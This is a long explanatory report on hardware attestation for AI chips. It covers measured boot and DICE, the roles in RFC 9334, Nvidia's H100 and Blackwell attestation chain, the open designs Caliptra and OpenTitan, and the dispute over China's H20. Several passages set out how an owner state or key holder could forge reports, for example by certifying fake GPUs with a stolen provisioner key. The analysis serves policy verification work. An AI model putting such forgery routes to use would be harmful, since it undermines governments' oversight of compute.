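# Hardware attestation for AI chips: who can verify the firmware, whether a state could defeat it, and which chips it misses

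## What attestation proves and what it leaves to trust

Hardware attestation lets a chip report to a distant party which low-level software it is running. As the chip starts, it records a fingerprint of that software. It then signs the record with a secret key built into the silicon and sends the result, an attestation report, to whoever asked for it. Servers and phones have used versions of this method for years. It has entered AI policy because the largest AI models need thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects that a government can count and control, unlike data or algorithms.

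*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would report their own location, so that an owner could show that nobody had diverted them to a country under export controls, and chips that would run only with a valid licence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes security features built into AI chips among six ways states could check one another's compliance with an agreement. A location report or licence check is only as reliable as the firmware that carries it out, and attestation is how a remote party would find out which firmware the chip is running.

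### Hashes, signatures and keys

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. It loads before any operating system or AI program. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with that hash. A measurement is the hash of a piece of firmware or of its settings, recorded as the chip starts.

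A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is real and the message has not changed since. A certificate is a signed statement about a public key, such as a manufacturer's statement that the key belongs to one of its chips. A fused key is a secret that the factory writes permanently into the silicon. Factories write other values in the same way. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, part of the documentation of an open-source security chip, describes a unique 256-bit identifier written into one-time-programmable memory early in manufacture.

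A chip starts in stages. Code in read-only memory runs first, whatever else is installed, and loads the next program, which loads the one after it. People often confuse the two ways of guarding this sequence.

Secure boot blocks unapproved code by having each start-up stage check the signature on the next and stop if the manufacturer's firmware signing key did not produce it. Measured boot lets the code run whether or not it is approved. It "does not verify the next entity", according to the online guide *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain*, and only records a hash of that code in a protected place for somebody to check later. The UEFI Forum (2019), the industry body behind the usual start-up standard for PCs, also distinguishes detecting a change from preventing a compromised start.

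Many chips use both secure boot and measurement. Unless the chip also blocks old versions, secure boot will run old firmware with a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. Measurement helps by letting an outsider detect the old version.

### A start in three stages

Suppose a chip loads three components: a loader, its main firmware and a control program. It keeps one running value, M, in a register that software cannot set directly. Software can only extend it, by the rule that Osborn and Challener (2013) give for the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip found in most PCs:

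`M_new = H(M_old || H(component))`

H is the hash function, and `||` joins the second value to the end of the first. Each component is hashed before it runs. The table compares an approved start with one in which somebody has changed a single byte of the main firmware. The values are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Stage | Component hash, approved | M, approved | Component hash, altered | M, altered |
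|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power on | none | 0000 | none | 0000 |
| Loader | 3f9c | a71e | 3f9c | a71e |
| Main firmware | 58d2 | 04bb | e1a4 | 7c03 |
| Control program | c610 | 9e57 | c610 | 2d8f |

The control program is identical in both runs, but the final values differ because each step uses the result of the previous one. The verifier, the party or program that checks the report, holds a reference value for approved firmware, 9e57. It receives 2d8f, so it rejects the report. If the chip also sends its list of component hashes, the verifier can redo the calculation and find that the mismatch begins at the main firmware.

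What happens after attestation depends on what the verifier controls. It might withhold a licence or flag the chip for inspection. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry association behind the Trusted Platform Module, states that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs results where nobody checks them.

Once running, the altered firmware can record a false hash for the control program, but it can't remove its own hash, which the loader put into the register before handing over control. As Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*, the extension step is a one-way hash, so nobody can remove a measurement. To change the register from 7c03 to the approved 9e57, the firmware would have to find an input x for which `H(7c03 || x) = 9e57`. With a 256-bit hash, that takes on the order of 2^256 attempts.

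Attestation is weakest at its first stage, the code in read-only memory, because no earlier stage measures that code. If it recorded an approved hash regardless of what it loaded, every later value could match and the verifier would not detect the problem. Engineers call the part of a chip on which every later check depends the root of trust. It usually consists of unchangeable code and a secret key, and the sequence of checks that starts from it is called the chain of trust.

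### Building the measurement into the key

A newer design does without the separate security chip and mixes the measurement into the key itself. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out the scheme, DICE for short. Let S be a secret unique to one chip and F the first firmware that the chip measures. The root of trust computes

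`K = H(S || H(F))`

or a variant, HMAC(S, H(F)), in which S serves as the key of a keyed hash. The variant protects S better. The root of trust then locks S until the next reset, erases any trace of it from memory, and only after that starts the firmware and hands it K.

Altered firmware F′ gets a different value, `K′ = H(S || H(F′))`. It has no access to S, so it cannot compute the K that the approved version would have received. Malware on the same chip therefore cannot use a stolen approval.

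Google's *Open Profile for DICE* repeats the step at each layer. The chip mixes each layer's value with the hash of the next program to produce the next layer's value, and it derives a pair of signing keys from each value. The manufacturer certifies the key pair that comes directly from S, and each layer's key then certifies the one above. Altered firmware still gets a valid certificate, but the certificate contains the altered firmware's measurement, so the verifier can see that the measurement is wrong.

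A legitimate security update changes K just as malware does, so the manufacturer has to keep track of a new identity after every update. The bigger problem here is that S could leak. The formula is public, and the hash of approved firmware often is too, so anyone who learns S can compute the approved K on an ordinary computer and sign whatever measurements they like. If only K leaks, a firmware update produces a new K and makes the old one obsolete. An update can't fix a leak of S, because every later key is derived from it, and Google's profile expects the factory to install S only once in most chips.

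### The fresh number and the five roles

A chip's owner could save a genuine report from a day when the chip ran approved firmware and send it again later. To prevent this, the verifier first sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) describes the exchange. The verifier opens a secure channel and sends the nonce. The trusted hardware gathers its evidence and signs it together with the nonce. The verifier then checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is included, and compares the evidence with its reference values.

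The number shows that the signature is recent, but not that the measurement is. A chip may have measured its firmware when it started weeks earlier, and if an attacker has changed the program in memory since then, the old measurement would remain unchanged. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, makes the signer responsible for ensuring that the values it signs are still current.

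That document, RFC 9334, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes most of the internet's technical standards. It also supplies the usual names for the parties. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. An endorser vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign properly, and a reference value provider supplies the values that the verifier compares with the evidence.

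When a government licenses the export of a GPU to a foreign data centre, the GPU is the attester and the government office that granted the licence is the relying party. The manufacturer would typically be both the endorser, because it certified the chip's key, and the reference value provider, because it wrote the firmware. If it also runs the checking service, it is the verifier too. The standard allows one organisation to hold several roles, so a government can receive a cryptographically valid result for which one company certified the key, supplied the reference values and did the checking. Nvidia's H100 has its own chain, in which a root of trust on the chip measures the firmware.

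### What a valid report establishes

If the signature is valid, the nonce is present, the certificates lead back to the manufacturer and the measurements match the reference values, the verifier can conclude that someone or something holding a key certified by the manufacturer signed these measurements after the verifier sent the nonce. Any further conclusion is an inference that depends on trusting particular people and processes.

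A matching measurement shows that the firmware is the version somebody approved, but not that it is harmless. If the official firmware contained a backdoor, it would still produce the measurement that the verifier expects. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a software hash "only becomes meaningful once tied to something real like an audit", and opaque hashes do not help where a state compels a cloud provider to install compromised builds.

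An attestation report also does not establish that the silicon matches its design. Measurements cover code and settings, but not the circuits that take the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues define roots of trust as, in most cases, the components that an endorser has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. The code that runs on those circuits can also go unmeasured. The DICE specification lets a manufacturer update the engine that computes K, and it warns that such updates do not change K and that customers must trust them.

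The key may also have left the chip. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that anyone who has a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports for arbitrary measurements without possessing the chip. In 2025, researchers did forge reports from server processors. A key can be extracted by attacking the hardware in the field, or it can leak before the chip is sold. In one provisioning method that Google allows, the factory injects a secret generated outside the chip, on the condition that nobody keeps a copy. Birkholz and colleagues point out that such a key has to exist unencrypted somewhere, and that its protection ranges from secure enclaves in silicon to a building with locked doors. A remote verifier cannot tell which protection was used.

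An attestation report contains little information about where the chip is or who runs it, unless another mechanism supplies it. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach et al., 2025) starts from the problem that cloud customers who rely on a trusted provider cannot tell from the attestation whether that provider is hosting them.

Attestation reports cover only the chips that send them. If a chip sends no report, a verifier cannot tell from that alone whether it is in a hidden data centre or has burnt out. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules from checking that no undeclared uses exist. Attestation helps mainly with the first. Even when a chip does report, the evidence may cover one workload and miss another beside it. Gloria Z gives a rough calculation for a data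 centre of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second. If the operator diverts 1 percent of that capacity, the hidden work runs at 10^17 operations a second. In a little under four months, it passes 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### When the owner is the adversary

Chip makers designed much of this technology for confidential computing, a commercial service meant to protect a cloud customer's data from the operator of the rented machine. A customer might want to process medical records, for example, without the operator's staff reading them. The processor therefore offers a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the operator is not supposed to read or alter. Attestation lets the customer confirm that the area is genuine and holds the right program before sending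 any data.

*Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a public draft from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists three kinds of attacker to keep out: a malicious insider at the cloud provider, another customer on the same machine, and an insider on the customer's own side. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to ensure that an attack by the platform's owner or operator is not "economically or logically viable", but concedes that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh those considerations differently. Its threat model covers software attacks and simple physical ones, such as monitoring the connections between components, but excludes chip scraping, electron-microscope probes and interference during manufacture or key injection. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* reports that AMD and Intel also exclude sophisticated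 physical attacks from their threat models.

ANSSI, the French state's cybersecurity agency, distinguishes four attackers in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025): a fellow customer, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain, including anyone with the power to coerce suppliers. It finds that vendors don't promise protection against the last two, and it doubts that the technology stops even a determined administrator. It advises customers who fear their cloud provider to choose another or to buy hardware and guard it themselves. That advice is sensible for a company, but an inspector under an international agreement can't follow it, because the provider is the party under inspection.

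In export control and international agreements, the chip's owner is the one who may cheat, and the owner may be a state or have a state's help. Such an owner has the chips in its building for years and can destroy a few to study them. Gloria Z adds that it also has leverage over hardware vendors and a large capacity for intelligence operations. O'Gara and colleagues say that protection against tampering would have to hold against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Baker and colleagues define an internationally effective method as one that works even against states determined to conceal violations. They find that on-chip security features face severe challenges, including untrusted suppliers.

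The two policy uses differ in whom the verifier has to distrust, which proposals tend to overlook. When the United States wants to know what has happened to an exported American chip, the manufacturer is on the verifier's side and the owner is the main suspect. In an agreement between rivals, one party will be asked to accept reports from the other's chips, certified by a company subject to the other's laws, so it has to worry about the owner and the manufacturer together. An arrangement good enough for tracking exports may be close to worthless for verifying such an agreement.

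Attestation can still be useful against a state. If every chip has its own secret key, extracting one key lets an attacker impersonate only that chip, and a violation large enough to worry governments would take thousands of chips. Forgery might therefore be possible but too slow or too conspicuous to be practical. That defence fails if one successful attack compromises a whole model line, or if the state obtains the manufacturer's certifying key and can create as many false identities as it needs. Gloria Z thinks most of the security problems can be fixed with open chip designs and years of hostile testing, and that the largest unresolved problem is the vendors' control of the keys.

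Whether a government should act on reports from AI chips therefore depends on three questions. The first is who, besides the manufacturer, can check the firmware behind a reference value. The second is whether a state with chip-analysis laboratories could make a chip produce false reports, and at what cost per chip. The third is how much even true reports are worth when many existing chips either cannot attest at all or are unregistered, meaning that the verifying party does not know that they exist, who owns them or where they are.

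## Nvidia's GPUs: who can check the firmware

Nvidia first added measured boot and attestation to its Hopper generation of AI chips, which includes the H100. It built these features for confidential computing and has published little about how they work inside. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the design from outside. They intercepted exchanges between an H100 and its driver, the program through which a computer controls its GPU, and compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents, talks and forum posts.

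### How an H100 starts

Three small processors on the H100 handle security and control: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor (SEC2). Some systems add a separate controller made by Microchip, which acts as an external root of trust. An Nvidia engineer gave the starting order on the company's developer forum, and Gu and colleagues worked out most of the steps:

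1. The Microchip controller, if there is one, and read-only code in the FSP both check the signature on the FSP's firmware.
2. The driver puts two firmware images for the GSP into the host computer's memory. It tells the FSP where to find the first and sends the hash, public key and signature that go with it.
3. The FSP checks that signature and lets the first image run. The first image then copies the second, the GSP's main control program, into GPU memory and checks it too.
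4. The GSP starts SEC2. This happens inside the chip, where the researchers could not observe it.

The computer's owner controls the driver and could tamper with the images, but the signature checks should then stop them from running.

Nvidia identified the processor that produces the attestation report as the FSP in a 2023 talk, but as SEC2 in its patents. Gu and colleagues consider the difference irrelevant to security because both processors lie inside the trusted boundary. That is fair from a cloud customer's point of view, but anyone who wants to inspect the reporting code has to know which processor runs it.

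### From the fused key to the result

Every H100 has its own device identity key. Nvidia burns the private half into the chip's fuses and keeps the public half to make the chip's certificate. According to Gu and colleagues, only SEC2 can read the private half. The GPU derives a second key, the attestation key, from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, much as in the DICE scheme. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports.

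A verifier begins with five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate. The driver supplies the other three, which belong to the provisioner (the Nvidia authority that certifies individual chips), the chip model and Nvidia's root authority. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one. It then checks the signatures up the chain and queries an Nvidia server to find out whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

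If the chain passes, the verifier requests the report. The report holds 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Measuring the whole state of a GPU would have been impractical, so Nvidia's engineers measured selected registers (small storage locations that hold the chip's settings and status).

The report also lists the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the GPU board. The verifier uses these to download a signed file of reference values for each from Nvidia. It checks the files through a second certificate chain and compares their values with the measurements. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and begin work.

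Two features of this procedure suit cloud customers better than inspectors. First, Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, whereas an inspector would want to know what a chip was running throughout a training run of several months. Second, confidential mode is optional, and the host computer turns it on and off. A cloud customer can refuse to send data to a GPU in normal mode, but an owner under inspection has no such customer to satisfy. An agreement would therefore have to require confidential mode and include some way to detect chips that were not using it.

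### What changed with Blackwell

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, uses the same attestation procedure for a single GPU, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, a job that the FSP does on Hopper.

Nvidia's first Hopper software let a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the host cannot read, use only one protected GPU. A later mode covered a server's eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. Nvidia extended attestation to the switches but left the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance, so someone with access to those links could read or alter the data.

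Blackwell encrypts the NVLink traffic between GPUs in hardware. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives eight GPUs as the maximum for one virtual machine. The feature arrived later than the chips. A user in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* at first could not get the links to appear in confidential mode, but later reported working eight-GPU systems with a newer driver.

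Confidential mode now slows Nvidia's GPUs only modestly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same eight-GPU server with the mode on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 percent of their throughput when running finished models and 10 to 13 percent when training. Asad and Grunseid assumed the security guarantee holds and did not test it. They also left out traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect. Large training runs use many servers, so an inspector would receive a separate set of reports for each one and would need other evidence of how the servers were working together.

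### Who supplies what the verifier relies on

The table lists the items behind a successful check.

| Item | Who produces it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| External root of trust, where fitted | Microchip | Microchip and anyone it admits |
| Read-only boot code | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Firmware for the FSP, GSP and SEC2 | Nvidia | Nvidia; outsiders get some of it as binary files |
| Device identity key | Nvidia, at manufacture | Nobody, if the fuses work as intended |
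| Attestation key | The GPU, using Nvidia's design | Anyone can check the public half |
| Provisioner, model and root certificates | Nvidia | Anyone can read them; only Nvidia sees how it guards the keys |
| 64 measurement records | The GPU, running Nvidia's firmware | Anyone can read the hashes; Nvidia knows what went into them |
| Reference values | Nvidia | Anyone can download them; only Nvidia can trace them all to source code |
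| Revocation status | Nvidia | Anyone can ask; Nvidia decides the answer |
| Remote verification service | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Local verification program | Nvidia | Anyone, because it is open source |
| Kernel driver | Nvidia | Anyone can read the open-source version |
| Protected area on the host processor | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD, and reviewers they admit |

The last row is there because Nvidia's confidential mode needs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and researchers forged reports from such processors in 2025.

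Nvidia is fairly open about the reference values themselves. The IETF, the standards body behind RFC 9334, documents a public Nvidia service from which anybody can list and download them. But Nvidia generates the values when it builds each driver and VBIOS, so a download tells the verifier which hash Nvidia approved and nothing about what the code does. Even the scope of a hash can be unclear. One outside developer had read the open verification code and still had to ask on the company's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

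Using a second company's attestation service does not necessarily give a customer an independent check of the GPU. In the arrangement Intel documents for its service, Intel verifies the processor and Nvidia's service verifies the GPU. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* also describes local verification, in which the customer runs the checking program. This removes Nvidia from the final comparison, but the program still needs Nvidia's reference values and revocation data. A verifier without an internet connection can use stored copies but may miss a recent revocation.

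Attestation can confirm that a chip's owner has not replaced the vendor's firmware, which is useful if the owner is the suspect. Nertney and Mandakolathur present it as the way to confirm that hardware vendors "did the right thing", but it cannot do that when the vendor wrote the measuring code, certified the key and supplied the expected measurements.

### What outside researchers could learn

Gu and colleagues had eight H100s, full control of the host computer and considerable expertise, so their results are a fair guide to what a capable customer can find out. They could read Nvidia's open-source kernel driver and its verification tools, and they added code to both to trace what happened. Most of the rest was closed, including the firmware on the security processors and the part of Nvidia's CUDA software that sends work to the GPU. Nvidia also lists encrypted firmware among the protections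 it added in the generations before Hopper, and an outsider with a copy of an encrypted firmware file cannot disassemble it.

The researchers also scanned the GPU's registers, which the host computer reaches through a 16-megabyte window. They read the window four bytes at a time, once in normal mode and once in confidential mode. Each scan took about 4.2 million reads.

| Result of a read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
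|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

Confidential mode hides most of the registers from the host. The scan could not show whether the 1,042 fields that still returned values are harmless. Nvidia has to leave some registers readable so that operators can manage the GPU, but it has not published a list of what each one does. Zeros are also ambiguous, because they could come from a protected register or from an address with no register. The researchers asked Nvidia to explain which registers remain exposed and why.

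The researchers then examined six routes by which data travels between the processor and the GPU. Nvidia encrypts the main contents, but on several routes they found unprotected control data that could let the host infer what the GPU was doing and sometimes interfere with the order of operations. They reported their findings to Nvidia. These weaknesses threaten a customer's privacy more than the truth of an attestation report. The researchers could not determine whether the sixth route, which carries the user's own programs and data, was properly protected, because the CUDA software that handles it is closed. They label their description of that route as speculation.

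The study's threat model assumes an attacker who can monitor the connection between processor and GPU, rewrite the VBIOS or pull the GPU out of the server, but not one who opens the chip package to probe the wiring inside. Nvidia's promises don't cover physical attacks on the silicon either, and Nertney and Mandakolathur put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. The H100 does not encrypt the memory inside its package, because Nvidia considers that memory safe from everyday physical attack tools. Gu and colleagues say that opening a modern GPU is difficult and likely to destroy it. That would discourage a cloud company's rogue employee, but a state that owns thousands of GPUs could accept losing some.

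### Who holds the keys

Inspecting the firmware would not help if someone could sign reports without running it. Gloria Z's warning that anyone who can certify a device key doesn't need a chip applies to Nvidia's five certificates. Someone who controlled the provisioner's key could certify a key held on an ordinary computer as belonging to a new H100. That computer could then sign the expected measurements, which are public, together with the verifier's nonce. The signatures would be genuine, and the revocation check would pass. A state could use these fake GPUs to account for real ones it had moved to a hidden site.

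Nvidia's published assurances cover only part of this risk. The company says the fused key is never visible to software, firmware or the host system. An outsider can't confirm that the factory kept no copy of the private key, or find out how many employees could authorise a false certificate. Comparing the reports with a list of genuine serial numbers would expose careless forgeries, but the list would also have to come from Nvidia. Gloria Z suggests spreading the trust across keys held by several parties, so that one company's key would no longer be enough.

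Anyone with a firmware signing key can make a chip accept altered firmware as official. Measurement should still catch the change, unless that person also alters the code that takes or reports the measurements. Such keys have leaked before. In 2023 a ransomware group published files stolen from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI, and the security company Binarly found private firmware signing keys among them. MSI had not colluded in the leak, though it may have been careless.

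Nvidia also controls revocation, so it could leave a compromised certificate in force. If an agreement let chips run only while they passed attestation, Nvidia could stop a country's chips by revoking their certificates, and the US government might order it to. A rival state would have reason to worry about both, even if every attestation report so far had been true.

### Who could check the firmware

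An inspector would have to read the source code to find out what approved firmware does, then compile that code with Nvidia's exact tools and settings and confirm that the result has the published hash. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source always gives an identical file. The inspector would also need the read-only boot code and a description of the hardware registers, since the effect of a line of firmware often depends on what a register controls. Checking that the finished silicon matches its design is a separate problem.

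Nvidia is the only candidate that already has all this. It can test its firmware more thoroughly than anyone else, and its assurance may be enough for a government that trusts the company. That assurance is of little use to a party that distrusts Nvidia or suspects that American law could coerce it.

An ordinary customer has the open driver, the verification tools and its own experiments, so it can repeat the work of Gu and colleagues but go no further. A very large customer has more bargaining power. Google's security teams reviewed AMD's secure processor in 2022 and Intel's confidential-computing technology in 2023, with the companies' cooperation, and found flaws in both. A similar review of Nvidia's GPUs would need access to the source code of all three security processors.

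A hired laboratory could do the same work under a confidentiality agreement, which is probably the easiest improvement to arrange because Nvidia would not have to publish anything. Gloria Z cites an audit by the security company Trail of Bits of WhatsApp's system for private AI processing. The auditors concentrated on settings that affected the system's behaviour but were missing from its measurements, a fault that an outsider with only the hashes would struggle to notice. For Nvidia, the laboratory would need the list of what each of the 64 records covers, and would have to rebuild the firmware itself instead of accepting a finished file. It would also have to repeat the work for each new driver or VBIOS, since each comes with new reference values. Everyone else would have to trust the laboratory, which Nvidia would presumably be paying.

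The US government could make access to the firmware a condition of export licences. It would want the source code and the build, and an audit of the rooms, staff and equipment that handle Nvidia's certificate keys. That might be enough for export control, but it would not reassure China. It might even increase China's distrust, since an American agency that knows the firmware in detail could exploit it more easily.

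A rival state would therefore want to check the firmware itself. It would need the source code, a build process it could repeat on its own computers, and a way to confirm that the chips it bought contained the same boot code. Nvidia and the US government have good reasons to refuse. The source code contains trade secrets, and a state that found a flaw in it could keep the flaw secret and use it, perhaps to falsify attestation reports. Reading rooms without internet access or copying equipment would make the trade secrets harder to steal, but an inspector could still remember a flaw.

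An international body with inspectors from both sides could review the firmware and publish its own reference values, so that verifiers no longer depended on Nvidia's. It would need the same material a rival state would need, plus advance notice of updates. If the body took weeks to approve an urgent security fix, chips would have to run firmware with a known flaw or fail attestation in the meantime. It would also need shared control of the certificate keys, or Nvidia could still certify chips without the body's knowledge.

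### China's questions about the H20

China has already faced the problem of being unable to check Nvidia's firmware. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. Only weeks earlier, the United States had agreed to let sales resume. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. It also mentioned calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

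Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, noted that the regulator did not name the experts, and iTnews' *Nvidia says its chips have no 'backdoors'* reported that it did not explain what the backdoor risks might be. The summons was not a finding against Nvidia, and Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty. One market analyst quoted by iTnews thought the move was largely symbolic, a response to similar American complaints about Chinese technology. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the H20 had a backdoor, and it may have had more to do with trade negotiations than with the chips.

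Nvidia immediately denied the allegation. A few days later it published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The reply argues that a secret control would help hackers, and cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. It recommends independent validation as part of sound security, but contains no source code, design documents or outside test results that Chinese officials could have used to check the denial.

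Attestation could not have settled the dispute either, since official firmware would match its reference values whether or not it contained a hidden function. China could test chips for suspicious behaviour, but a function that waits for a secret command may never appear in a test. Nvidia can't easily prove that its closed firmware has no such function. Later in 2025 the company was privately demonstrating an optional location feature based on the chips' confidential-computing functions, TRT World reported, and Chinese regulators questioned whether such features could serve as backdoors.

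### Can commercial interest stand in for inspection?

Writing in June 2026 as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z calls hardware auditability the biggest problem for this approach. Attestation is meant to replace trust in a machine's operator with evidence, but Z argues that if the chip's design, supply chain and manufacture are all hidden, users have to trust the vendor instead. Letting an auditor into the factory would shift that trust to the auditor.

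Gloria Z treats reproducible builds and published chip designs as a matter of effort. Engineers already know how to produce both, but vendors have to be willing. Proving where a key came from is harder, and there is no settled method. Outsiders cannot find out by testing who has a copy of a key.

There is still a reasonable case for relying on the vendor. Nvidia sells chips around the world, and the discovery of a backdoor would damage its business far beyond the country that found it. Nvidia made a similar point in its reply to China, warning that backdoors would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". Gloria Z argues that an AI agreement could also reuse technology that Apple, Google and WhatsApp pay to develop. These companies want to prove to users that they cannot read private AI conversations, which requires auditable software and trustworthy hardware.

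Commercial interest protects best against a backdoor that Nvidia chose to put in every chip, because so many people could find it. It protects less well against a secret government order, a false certificate issued to one customer, or a stolen key. A company also gains little from defending its products against a hostile state if its customers mainly fear dishonest cloud staff. Gloria Z expects the weak points to be mundane, such as neglected updates, ignored revocations and signature checks that don't verify anything.

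Nvidia's interest in selling chips can also conflict with a government's interest in knowing where they go. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that US authorities are investigating allegations that Megaspeed, a customer and cloud partner of Nvidia, diverted advanced chips to China. Nvidia has responded by promising to hire three compliance and security officers and to require a tracking tool in some foreign data centres. The allegations concern shipments and give no reason to think Nvidia has falsified an attestation report. But they make it harder to argue that one company's incentives are good enough for a government to leave it in charge of the firmware, the keys and the checking service, particularly when open designs such as Caliptra already let outsiders read security firmware.

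## Caliptra and OpenTitan: firmware that outsiders can inspect

Nvidia keeps the H100's security firmware closed, but it helped found Caliptra, an open-source project that publishes security firmware of the same kind. Caliptra and OpenTitan, which Google and several partners built, are the two main open designs for a root of trust. With either one, a government could study the code that signs a chip's reports without asking the manufacturer for access.

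### Who makes them and what they publish

OpenTitan's first product is a separate security chip beside the processors on a circuit board. The non-profit company lowRISC, a spin-out from the University of Cambridge, maintains the design. The university names Google and the Taiwanese chip makers Winbond and Nuvoton among the members of the OpenTitan coalition.

Caliptra is a block of circuitry that a designer places inside a larger chip, such as a GPU. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded it, and it joined the CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project for open hardware, in December 2022, according to CHIPS Alliance (2022). Anyone may use the design or contribute to it. A committee of the four founders decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to the slides in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). All four companies are American, so a rival state could read every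 change to Caliptra without having a vote on it.

| | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Separate chip | Block inside a larger chip |
| Published | Circuit description, boot code, documentation | Specification, circuit description, boot code, firmware, test results |
| Left to the manufacturer | Production and key injection | Production, key injection and the whole of the surrounding chip |
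| Known products, late 2026 | Chromebooks | Storage controllers and server-management chips |

A root of trust is harder to bypass when it is built into the larger chip. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a separate security chip by interfering with its external connections.

Caliptra is also small enough for a government laboratory to study in full, unlike an entire GPU. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, counts 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62 percent of them in cryptographic hardware. The circuit description is more than 300,000 lines long.

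### Where the designs have shipped

Chromebooks with an OpenTitan chip were on sale by March 2026, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). Google also expected to install the chips in its data centres later that year.

Caliptra has mostly been added to server components other than the main processors. TechPowerUp reproduces ScaleFlux's announcement of the first solid-state drive controller with Caliptra. Axiado has built Caliptra into a processor that manages server security. PUFsecurity (2026), a supplier of key-storage circuits, says that server-management chips from ASPEED contain Caliptra, and so do products from several unnamed memory makers.

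No maker seems to have publicly named an AI accelerator that contains Caliptra. Announcements about AMD's MI400, Nvidia's Rubin and Microsoft's Maia 200 do not appear to mention it, though a company could include the block without advertising it. Suppliers expect demand. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* describes a Rambus security product for AI chip designers that fits around an unmodified Caliptra core. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written soon after the project's launch, predicted that Microsoft and Google would require it in every processor, networking chip and storage controller they bought, but there is still little public sign of that for the chips that matter most to an AI agreement.

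### How Caliptra starts a chip

Caliptra's original mode of operation leaves much of the work to the surrounding chip:

1. When the power comes on, the main chip's boot code and Caliptra's boot code start together.
2. The main chip passes Caliptra its firmware. Caliptra's boot code checks the signatures, measures the firmware and runs it.
3. The main chip loads its own firmware in stages. Each stage measures the next and deposits the result in Caliptra before running it.
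4. When a verifier sends a nonce, Caliptra signs it along with the measurements.

The third step is the weak point because the manufacturer's own code, which may be closed-source, takes those measurements. If that code submits a false hash, Caliptra will sign it. The specification lists this as a possible attack but gives no countermeasure.

Version 2.0 added a mode in which Caliptra does more of the checking. It authenticates a signed list of approved hashes, hashes the main chip's firmware itself, and compares the result with the list before switching on the signal that lets the firmware run. The chip's designer still has to wire the chip so that nothing can run without the signal, and that wiring is not part of the published design.

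Neither mode makes the firmware that Caliptra measures open to inspection. If Nvidia put Caliptra in a future GPU, outsiders could find out exactly how the chip measured its main control program and still not know what that program did.

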